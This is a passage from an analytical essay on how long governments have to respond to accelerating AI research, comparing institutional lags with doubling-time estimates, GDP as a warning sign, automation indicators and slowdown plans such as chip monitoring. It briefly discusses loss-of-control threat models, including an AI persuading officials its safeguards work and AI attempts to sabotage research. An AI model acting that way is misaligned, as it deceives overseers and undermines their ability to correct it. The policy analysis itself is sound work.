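| Efficiency of AI software | 4.5 months | 1.07 | 16 | About 10,000 |
| Length of tasks AI can do | 3 months | 1.11 | 64 | About 1 million |

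These figures are calculations rather than forecasts. The 4.5-month figure for training efficiency comes from Chan and colleagues. The three-month figure for task length comes from METR, and task length becomes an unreliable measure long before it has increased a millionfold.

If the response lag is shorter than the doubling time, the quantity will not have doubled by the time the response takes effect. A measure that takes two weeks is well within the doubling time in every row of the table. A rule that takes five years is within it only when output grows by less than about 15% a year.

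To get a deadline from the growth factor, somebody has to decide how much growth is too much. Suppose the reporting duty has to be in force before AI software becomes 16 times as efficient as it was when companies fully automated their research. With that gain, the same computers could run 16 times as many AI researchers. A duty that takes 18 months to come into force would just meet the deadline, while one that takes five years would miss it by more than nine doublings in efficiency.

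This method assumes that the doubling time stays constant throughout the lag. If each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software would become about 3,400 times as efficient in 18 months instead of 16 times, although their equation is close to breaking down by then. If the returns to research effort, r, were only 0.7, progress would slow, and efficiency would rise roughly a hundredfold in five years instead of 10,000-fold.

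The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. In Ord's example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A gain of about 120 points doubles those odds. A program rated 2,400 that gains 120 points a year therefore has a doubling time of one year if measured by its odds and 20 years if measured by its rating.

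Estimates for AI software differ widely for similar reasons. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. Over an 18-month lag, the price would fall 27-fold at the slowest rate and 27,000-fold at the fastest. Neither figure measures how much more harm the AI could do, because software that is 16 times as efficient might be no more dangerous in one field and far more dangerous in another.

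### From the warning to the point of no return

The window can also be the sum of the doublings between a warning and a point of no return. If the first takes D months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

window = D × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

Chan and colleagues use this formula to find when AI progress would become ten times as fast. Calculating a response window also requires choosing a warning and a point of no return, and the examples below use illustrative assumptions for both.

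Suppose officials learn immediately that AI has fully automated research at a leading company, and the point of no return comes four doublings of software efficiency later. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (D) and each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before (q), the window is about 12.5 months. It would be 18 months if every doubling took 4.5 months.

A late warning shortens the window even if the point of no return is still four doublings away. Five doublings after full automation, software is 32 times as efficient and the next doubling takes only about five weeks. The four remaining doublings take about three months in total. Officials who counted only the doublings left would not notice that they had lost three quarters of their time.

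In *Climate tipping points*, climate scientists Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) similarly define urgency as the time needed to react divided by the time left to prevent a bad outcome. A ratio above 1 means people have lost control. Lenton and colleagues multiply this ratio by the probability of the outcome and the damage it would do, so a short window counts as an emergency only if the risk is also high.

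For a melting ice sheet or a dying forest, they argue that the time left may already be close to zero, while cutting net greenhouse-gas emissions to zero would take at least 30 years. For the reporting duty, with a 12.5-month window, their ratio of response time to time left is 0.04 for the two-week version, 1.4 for the 18-month version and 4.8 for the five-year version.

The sum of doublings is calculated as if progress were smooth, but companies improve AI in steps. Ord defines a doubling time as the length of one round of improvement divided by the number of doublings it brings. If every round took three months and brought one doubling, the window after the late warning would last a year instead of three months. If every round brought four doublings, the next model after the warning would be at the point of no return, and officials would see no intermediate model. Ord warns that such large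 jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

One proposal would require leading companies to report how long each round of model development takes, especially the main training run and later training on problems with checkable answers. Officials could use those figures to judge whether they will see several more models or only one before the point of no return.

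### Three estimates for one reporting duty

The table compares the three versions of the reporting duty with each estimate of the window. The first column of results uses the time from the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima, and in the others, the point of no return comes four doublings after the warning.

| Time to bring in the duty | Sped-up history: 3 months | Constant doublings: 18 months | Shrinking doublings: 12.5 months | Shrinking doublings, late warning: 3 months |
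|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| 18 months | 15 months late | Just in time | 5.5 months late | 15 months late |
| Five years | Almost 5 years late | 3.5 years late | 4 years late | Almost 5 years late |

The 18-month duty is the only response that would be in time under some methods and late under others. A government that could act in two weeks could choose a response without first settling the argument about acceleration, and one that needed five years would be late under every estimate. The two three-month windows are the same length by coincidence, since one comes from the history of the atomic bomb and the other from an assumed number of doublings.

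Reporting could also lengthen the window by warning officials earlier. If the point of no return came nine doublings after full automation, officials who learned of full automation at once would have about 17 months to respond, while those who learned of it five doublings later would have three months. But the reporting duty would have to be in force before companies automated their research, so even the two-week version would not provide this warning if officials waited for proof before using it.

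### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the 12.5-month calculation. The values for r are the extremes of Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals, with β held at 1.01. The initial jump in the pace of software progress ranges from twofold to 32-fold, as in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| Change to the calculation | Resulting window |
|---|---|
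| First doubling takes 2.25 or 9 months | 6.2 or 25 months |
| Point of no return lies two or eight doublings away | 7.9 or 16.7 months |
| r is 3.21 or 0.38 | 5.7 or 39 months |
| Pace jumps twofold or 32-fold at full automation | 6.2 months or 12 days |
| Warning comes five doublings late, with four still to go | 3.2 months |

The size of the initial jump affects the length of the window most. With the central estimate of an eightfold jump, the window would last about seven weeks. A two-week response could still succeed in that time, but it would fail after a 32-fold jump. Training runs that last three months might prevent such a rapid start.

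When progress accelerates, the distance to the point of no return has little effect on the response window. Moving that point from four doublings away to eight adds only about four months, and moving it any further adds at most two more, because the later doublings are so short. If progress slows instead, the distance matters much more, and with r at 0.38, the same move from four doublings to eight lengthens the window from 39 months to more than 21 years.

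A late warning leaves officials less time to respond, whether progress accelerates or slows. If progress accelerates and the point of no return is fixed at four doublings after full automation, missing only the first doubling takes away 4.5 months, more than a third of the window. Officials lose a smaller share if progress slows, because the early doublings are then the shortest.

A more basic choice is what to measure. If the harm depended on world output, and output grew at 3% a year, four doublings would take 94 years and all three versions of the duty would be in time.

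The institution's own lag has an unusually wide range compared with the other inputs. It runs from two weeks to five years, a factor of about 130, while the values of r in the table change the window only about sevenfold. Governments also have more control over the lag than over r or the initial jump, since they can draft measures and grant legal powers in advance.

### Why a single figure for "time left" misleads

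The chance that a response comes in time is more useful than the average length of the window, because an average can hide the cases in which the response fails. Suppose a government thinks the window is equally likely to last 3, 12 or 39 months. The average is 18 months, but a response that takes 18 months would be late in two of the three cases. Shortening the response to 13 months would leave the chance of being in time at one third, while shortening it to ten months would double that chance to two thirds.

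An uncertain point of no return can produce an even wider range. Lenton and colleagues cite estimates that the Amazon rainforest could reach a tipping point after losing 20% to 40% of its forest cover. It lost about 17% between 1970 and 2019. At that average rate, the lower threshold was about nine years away in 2019 and the higher one about 66. Stating only the midpoint would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

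Estimates of the threshold can also change while institutions prepare. About two decades before 2019, the United Nations' climate panel introduced the idea of tipping points and considered them likely only if the world warmed by more than 5°C. Its 2018 and 2019 reports suggested that some could occur between 1°C and 2°C. The window was shorter than officials had thought, although the climate had changed less abruptly than the estimate.

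How long the response window stays open depends on the purpose of the response. Lenton and colleagues suggest that it may be too late to prevent about 10 metres of sea-level rise, but that people can still affect how fast it happens. The rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2°C. Similarly, a reporting duty that came too late to warn governments about the start of an intelligence explosion might still help them investigate an incident or decide which AI systems to pause.

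## Why GDP may give the warning too late

In the earlier calculation, a warning that came five doublings late cut the response window from about a year to three months. Gross domestic product (GDP), the official measure of a country's output, already gives governments one sign of faster growth. Many growth models and some definitions of takeoff also measure output by world GDP. But GDP could look normal until it is too late to respond.

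### Losing control before output grows

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could come well before or well after growth in world output accelerates to about 9% a year or more. He defines that point as when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which could happen gradually and years before any visible disaster.

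Better AI would cause both events, but not necessarily through the same abilities or after the same delay. Anyone who relies on GDP as an alarm has to assume that the abilities and delays roughly match, and Kokotajlo sees little reason to expect that.

AI might shift political power before it has much effect on GDP. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might gain a great deal from one brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day. New products and robots also need testing, factories and customers, which can take years. Power can change hands faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not need force at all if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that people asking for more were too cautious.

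*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so that very capable systems could exist without making most people richer. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer solve safety problems.

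Kokotajlo describes two futures in which GDP misleads people about takeoff. In the first, people see profitable AI products and several smaller accidents, but new technology spreads so slowly that growth stays near 3%. They lose control during this period, before growth jumps to 300% a year. In the second, a government puts a country's main computing centres into one project and suddenly produces human-level AI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so it replaces few workers. People soon lose control of it, yet output rises gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

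These examples show that the two dates can differ, but not which is likely to come first. Kokotajlo thinks the number of scenarios makes an early loss of control more likely, but that number is weak evidence without a probability for each scenario, and he calls his own arguments inconclusive. If output accelerated first, officials relying on GDP could make the opposite mistake and conclude that they had no time left when they still had years.

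### The evidence from 1700

Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks other societies could do little by then to change the outcome. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850.

A reader challenged this in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The British population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while common estimates are closer to 50-fold.

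Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better warning sign than world growth, because growth would probably accelerate there first.

On a modern timescale, the same history would have American output double in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would recognise a new era only at the end of the second doubling, with almost no warning. Taking the first doubling seriously would give years of warning.

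Christiano's objection, according to Kokotajlo, is that he expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before much better systems exist. By contrast, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in the same discussion, who say that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring, which can reduce output at first. If AI followed that pattern, growth might slow while AI was becoming dangerous.

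### The case for GDP

A version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk includes Kokotajlo's replies to several objections. To the objection that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure, he replies that it measures the wrong thing, and that he would prefer an imprecise measure of the right one. Another objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a loss of control, so output should rise first. He replies that growth might not accelerate until AI had automated, say, 30% of human tasks, which could include enough tasks to cause a loss of control. The 30% figure is only an illustration, so his reply shows that the objection is not decisive but does not refute it.

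GDP is also hard to manipulate. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test or publish only its best results, but it cannot make a large economy grow at 10% a year that way. Statistical offices outside the AI industry compile the figures, which cover almost everything people buy. Several years of very fast growth in several countries would be strong evidence that AI was transforming the economy.

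A small rise in GDP would be harder to interpret, because building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them is useful. GDP is therefore better for confirming that a transformation is under way than for giving the first warning of one.

### What the figures miss

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends and continues to revise it for years. In January 2009 it estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It changed the figure to 6.2% a month later and eventually to more than 8%. Most revisions are smaller, but the errors in early estimates are often large enough to hide the start of an acceleration.

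Economists also need several quarters of data to recognise a new trend. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Officials who waited for a full year of GDP figures after a company fully automated its AI research would get them after about 13 months. In the earlier example with four doublings, each faster than the last, the response window closed after 12.5 months.

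GDP also leaves out much of what AI is worth to its users, because it values products at the price people pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that used online choice experiments to find how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was well above the companies' revenue.

Cheaper services can reduce measured output. If a customer pays $5 for a contract drafted by an AI system instead of $500 for one drafted by a lawyer, spending falls by $495 until the customer spends the savings on something else. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but they can capture the full drop only if they treat the two contracts as the same service.

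AI that companies use internally is harder still to detect. National accounts usually value a company's own research at what it costs. If AI systems did the work of a million researchers and their computers cost $10 billion a year to run, GDP would include roughly $10 billion for that work, however valuable the discoveries were.

Even perfect statistics might show nothing, because AI research could accelerate without the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research feedback loop to accelerate. In this invented example, algorithms improve faster and faster, but each doubling of their efficiency does less for the economy:

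| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Time it takes | Gain in broad capability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 20% |
| Second | 6 months | 10% |
| Third | 3 months | 5% |

Broad capability grows by a little over 20% a year throughout, so the economic data would not show that the speed of research was repeatedly doubling. The danger would depend on whether the narrow skills included a harmful one, such as breaking into computers.

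### Computer security, biology and jobs

A late economic warning matters more for some harms than for others. It may not matter much for job losses, because these depend on employers adopting AI, and governments publish employment figures every month. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Officials could still respond too late if employers adopted AI faster than workers could retrain, but they would not have to look inside an AI company to find the problem.

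In computer security, the same AI system can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for a defender to repair. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* whether defenders can put such abilities to use before harmful uses spread. A repair protects only the computers that install it. Microsoft released one for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack hit more than 200,000 computers, many of which had not received the update. AI could help install repairs sooner, although a hospital might still have to test each one before using it on medical equipment.

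In biology, design is already a small part of the time it takes to get a new product to people. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a COVID vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and by the end of 2021 only about half of the world's people had completed a first course of any COVID vaccine. If AI had made the design instantaneous and changed nothing else, people would have received the vaccine two days sooner. Faster trials and better factories could save much more time, but someone who used AI to design a virus would not have to wait for trials or factories.

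GDP also would not show the order in which AI abilities arrive, which can affect safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI that predicts how and when people might use biological or other weapons. If that ability improved before AI could help build the weapons, faster progress might make people safer.

### Earlier indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of that change. Cunningham and colleagues add a list of data that companies could publish. The table compares four of the most direct measures with company revenue, which is closer to GDP.

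| Indicator | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Automation inside a company | Whether the work is important or speeds up progress |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Faster improvement of software | The cause, and the best performance AI can reach |
| Division of research spending | A shift from people to AI researchers | How good the AI's work is |
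| Length of tasks AI can do | Abilities that firms have yet to use | Messy projects that involve many people |
| Company revenue | Adoption by paying customers | Free use and use inside the company |

Anthropic publishes the share of its research that AI does with only broad human supervision, but its own models rated the work. OpenAI reports how much its researchers use coding agents and how often tasks of different lengths need human help, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Google has described its use of AI in research mostly in general terms. Chan and colleagues call the coverage of such voluntary reports "incomplete and uneven". METR's assessment is a rare outside check, but it covered only Anthropic, and the public cannot see most of the best evidence.

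Outside researchers estimate the pace of algorithmic progress, but the figures Cunningham and colleagues list for leading systems range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Over the 18 months it might take to pass a narrow law, efficiency would rise about fivefold at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one. The main obstacle to a more precise estimate is that companies have published little about how much computation they have used for training since 2024.

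Efficiency can also improve without AI becoming more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of a test on which reaching a score of 50% gets cheaper every year while the best score remains 75%.

The largest gap in the published data is how much companies spend on AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experiments and these AI researchers, weighted by what the company spends on each. Suppose staff and experiments grow 1.7-fold in six months while the computing power for AI researchers grows a hundredfold. If AI researchers account for an average of 1% of spending over that period, research effort grows about 1.8-fold. If they account for 10%, it grows about 2.6-fold. Outsiders can therefore learn little from OpenAI's report of a hundredfold rise in the share of research computing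 used for coding agents unless they also know what share of spending goes to AI researchers.

METR measures how long a task AI models can complete, and does so independently of the companies that build them, but its measurements are unreliable for the longest tasks. Auditors check the revenue of listed companies, but revenue figures for private ones often come from the companies themselves or from press reports. Kokotajlo considers the stock-market value of AI companies a much better sign than GDP, because investors can react to future profits. But investors may also react to excitement, and they cannot price in a breakthrough they have not heard about.

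Some signs could be misleading. Researchers may become more valuable as AI helps them with part of their work, so a company might hire more of them shortly before it needs almost none. The most revealing measures are among the hardest to obtain. Companies like to advertise good test results, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates information about AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, and disclosing AI attempts to sabotage research could damage a company's reputation.

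An indicator also needs a threshold that triggers action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of these measures that would trigger limits on automation. If officials wait until the figures rise to debate the right threshold, the debate will add to the institutional lag. A single low threshold could cause false alarms, so it may be safer to combine measures. For example, AI might start making more of a company's major decisions while errors in its work become more common. Either change alone could be harmless, but together they would be a reason to investigate.

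### Is an explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

In his November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubts that people should spend so much effort debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He argues that even at the present steady pace, AI will probably become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, so an explosion may be no more dangerous than that steady progress and might not even look different from it. In three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

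The response-window calculation can test this argument. The table uses the same software efficiency figures as before to compare doublings of constant length with doublings that each take less time than the last.

| Point of no return | Window with steady progress | Window with accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| Four doublings away | 18 months | 12.5 months |
| Ten doublings away | 45 months | 17.5 months |

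Smith is right about the slowest and fastest institutions, since a rule that takes five years would be late in all four cases and a measure that takes two weeks would be in time in all of them. But the argument about acceleration matters a great deal for a legislature that can pass a law in 18 months. That law would have more than two years to spare with steady progress and ten doublings, but would be about two weeks late with accelerating progress.

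Smith also argues that slowing AI would barely help if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace might move the start from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he does not believe governments could stop progress altogether. He considers a few extra years small compared with the danger, but they are substantial compared with institutional lags, since two years is enough to pass many narrow laws and five is about what a contested safety rule takes.

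He would reply that laws and safety research could not keep up once the explosion had begun, because superintelligent AI would then make the important decisions. He accepts that slowing down might work if progress stayed steady, so his view of the policy depends on which kind of progress people expect. If he is right about what happens once an explosion begins, its start is the point of no return, and governments would need a warning from inside the AI companies before automated research had much effect on GDP.

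## Slowing growth or speeding up institutions

Governments can lengthen the response window by slowing AI or the growth it causes, or shorten the institutional lag by preparing and deciding faster. Slowing down postpones some of AI's benefits and usually requires rivals to cooperate. Speeding up institutions sacrifices less output but leaves less time to consult people, catch mistakes and prevent abuses of power.

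### The growth limit in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement post, *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use billions of these systems to work on safety. They also limit economic growth, partly to keep the balance of power stable. If the two economies started at equal size, and American output grew by 150% a year while Chinese output grew by 100%, the American economy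 would be nine times as large as China's within ten years.

Summaries differ on the growth limit. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, countries cap growth at one doubling a year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's own rule, which caps "total robot and compute production at 'only' 4x annual growth", so production of robots and AI chips could double every six months. The rule does not limit GDP directly, and GDP would probably grow more slowly than the number of robots, because it also depends on land, power stations and other things that take longer to expand.

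The reported growth figures differ too:

| Source | What it reports | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's rule, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* | Robot and chip production may grow fourfold a year | 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Cap of one doubling a year | 12 months |
| 80,000 Hours | GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33 | 13.5 months |
| *Plan A by AI 2040* | US growth of just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039 | 14 months |
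| Scenario's footnote, as quoted by a reader of the announcement | World GDP grows about 200-fold in the 2030s | 16 months on average |

The last three rows are close enough that they could describe the same forecast, since world output could grow more slowly than American output and start from a lower rate. "One doubling a year" fairly describes the economy's growth rate in the scenario, but it is misleading as a description of the rule.

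The limit works through permits that companies can buy and sell (cap-and-trade). In 2032 the United States has permits for 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans, and for computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000. AI-driven industry may operate only in special economic zones, which all the countries in the agreement monitor.

The review predicts that permits would cost more than $200,000, and a rough calculation supports this. If a permit cost $200,000, Binder's $30,000 robot, replacing labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, would earn back the price of both in less than 11 months. With returns that high, companies would bid up the price of permits, at least until robots became common enough to push wages down.

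Even with the limit, most institutions would fall behind the economy. At 85% growth a year, output would grow about 22-fold in the five years it takes to make a contested safety rule. Kokotajlo agrees that his slowdown would feel extremely fast. He expects society to change more slowly than technology, because people would still think at their normal speed, but faster than it does today, because AI assistants would help them.

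The plan gains much more time by limiting AI itself. A five-year rule that officials began in 2030 would take effect five years before superintelligence arrived. The growth limit would help less with problems such as unemployment or land use, which depend on how fast the economy changes.

### Enforcing the agreement

In the scenario, neither country has to trust the other, because each can see where the other's chips are. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Alexander reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare, so governments would have to start developing it before they needed the agreement.

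If the agreement broke down, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and could race faster. Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". Under the plan, each country could respond by destroying the computers its rival had built since the signing. It could use remote kill switches, or both countries could put their new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

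How much time this gains or loses depends on how strongly AI research relies on computing power. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The table applies that estimate to the 12.5-month response window in the earlier example, on the assumption that a tenfold increase in computing power would speed up research as much as a tenfold cut would slow it down.

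| Computing power for AI research | Response window | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 75 months | 44 to 100 months |
| Unchanged | 12.5 months | |
| Ten times as much | 2 months | 1.6 to 3.6 months |

A tenfold cut would probably leave enough time for a rule that takes five years, though not at the low end of the range. But if the agreement collapsed after allowing computing power to grow tenfold, even a law that takes 18 months would be more than a year late, when it might otherwise have been only a few months late. Kokotajlo thinks computing power could grow tenfold or a hundredfold before a collapse, which is why the plan depends so heavily on being able to destroy the new chips.

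The AI Futures Project suggests limiting computing power instead of relying mainly on limits to AI capability. This would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power available for a sudden jump in AI capability. But it would also leave fewer computers for useful work, and so reduce growth.

The reviewer thinks the risk depends less on how fast an explosion goes than on how much researchers already know about making AI safe when it starts. If researchers learned enough during the agreement, the world might be safer even if a later explosion went faster.

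Limiting robots may be harder than limiting chips. Officials can compare chips by how many calculations they perform each second, but the AI Futures Project admits that robots have no such natural unit. A factory arm, a self-driving lorry and a humanoid might each count as one robot. The reviewer also sees no obvious formula that both China and the United States would accept. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country had when the agreement was made. The reviewer recommends leaving the robot limit out of the main agreement and negotiating it a year or two later.

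### Why the delay would end

Alexander gives several reasons for limiting the slowdown to a decade or two. Arms-control agreements often collapse, as New START did after the war in Ukraine began, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in force for barely two years. A longer slowdown would also give a secret project more time to succeed. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so someone might eventually train a dangerous system on university computers, which inspectors could not find. And a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

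The AI Futures Project also considered Plan S, an almost complete halt of AI research for an unspecified period. The halt would avoid years of explosive growth and give governments more time to respond to everything else. But slower growth would leave less money to compensate people who lost out, which the reviewer thinks could make the halt less politically stable. Enforcing it might also require intrusive surveillance, because the line between legitimate and banned research would be unclear.

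The group does not expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, its members put the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Semafor compares the cooperation in the scenario to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo replies that every alternative he knows of is worse, including the present race.

### Is the economics believable?

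The economic commentator James Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence may arrive soon but rejects the scenario's growth forecast. In *Week In Review #41*, he describes the forecast as 50% growth in 2032 and an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12% (80,000 Hours gives 8% by 2036–37). He thinks physical, economic and political obstacles make such growth impossible. He argues that public backlash would be certain, given that Rhode Island has already regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. He also suggests that readers may reasonably doubt the rest of a scenario that depends on one absurd premise.

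Some of the published figures support his doubts. Alexander reports that the government pays every citizen a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, while annual growth of 85% would raise output only 3.4-fold. The payment is linked to the production of computing power, which grows faster than the economy, but the economy could not support such a rise for long unless the price adjustment explains most of it. The AI Futures Project calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and has invited economists to improve it.

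The objection is weaker as an argument against limiting AI. If obstacles in the real world held growth to 5% a year, a cap of one doubling a year would never take effect and would cost almost nothing. An AI system could also escape control or help someone make a weapon while the economy grew at an ordinary rate. But the plan relies on rapid growth to pay for the dividend that keeps voters supporting it, so slow growth could weaken that support.

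The reviewer expects growth of 30% to 60% a year under the weaker restrictions that governments seem likely to adopt. Output would then double every 18 months to two and a half years. A narrow law that took 18 months would roughly keep up with the economy, but output would grow fourfold to tenfold before a rule that took five years came into effect.

### An extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a smaller request in September 2026, calling for an extra year or two. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

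In the earlier example, a one-year delay would extend the window from 12.5 to 24.5 months, so a law that takes 18 months would arrive 6.5 months early instead of 5.5 months late. A two-year delay would extend the window to about three years, still two years too short for a rule that takes five years. These figures assume that the delay comes after the first warning and before the point of no return. A delay before anyone sees a reason to act helps only if governments use it to prepare.

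The American government has refused to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race with China. President Trump's case is that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, a country that slowed down alone might gain a few years of safety and then lose its independence.

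Rendall and his co-authors answer that racing is dangerous even for the country in the lead. Its rival might overtake it or start a war for fear of being left behind. Both countries might also neglect safety and lose control of the AI they built. They find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could start a race by trying to get ahead. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and with other countries.

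Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese companies build on American advances. The strategy avoids waiting years for a treaty, but it would fail if Chinese companies could make the same advances themselves.

### When delay is worth its cost

Slower adoption can be valuable even if a technology turns out to be safe. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models a technology that raises productivity but may also cause a disaster. Society learns about the risk over time, and some industries cannot easily abandon the technology once they depend on it. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs.

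Suppose a new AI system would earn an industry $10 billion a year, and in two years everyone will know whether it is harmful. If it is, an industry that already depends on it will lose $100 billion. Adopting it now brings in $20 billion in that time, so waiting is better if the chance of harm is above 20%. If the industry could switch back for only $10 billion, it would gain by adopting immediately, even if harm were certain.

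Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. If a more productive technology can do proportionately more damage, there is more to lose by spreading it before anyone understands the risk. Firms tend to adopt too quickly because others bear part of the damage.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Laboratory tests might reveal a dangerous ability before release, but some problems appear only when millions of people use a system. If most learning comes from use, a small trial may be better than a ban.

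Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. The gain from one more year of AI is worth 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6% (1% of six times a year's consumption), so people should continue using AI.

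The balance changes as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, since the 1% risk then costs as much as the growth is worth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of each further doubling of consumption | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total extinction risk |
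|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as the last | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 1% | Half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 2% | Either | Before starting | Unchanged | None |

In the model, a one-point change in the yearly risk is enough to cut the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so the model is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for setting policy. Jones also shows that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because using AI and forgoing it could then both save lives.

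The same reasoning gives a rough test for a delay. A one-year delay that left consumption 10% lower in every later year would be worthwhile if it reduced the total chance of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points (0.10 divided by six). RAND, an American research institute, estimated that an economy that embraces AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that uses AI only as specialised tools. Using that figure, the delay would need to reduce the chance of extinction by only about 0.6 points.

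These thresholds are too high if growth would eventually stop at the same level anyway, because a delayed economy would catch up. They are too low if the delay also postponed cures for common diseases. The answer therefore depends on several assumptions:

| Delay is more likely to be worthwhile if | Delay is more likely to be a loss if |
|---|---|
| Researchers or governments use the time to reduce the risk | The same danger arrives later, unchanged |
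| Harm would be permanent | People could repair the damage cheaply |
| Rivals slow down too, or are far behind | A less careful rival takes the lead |
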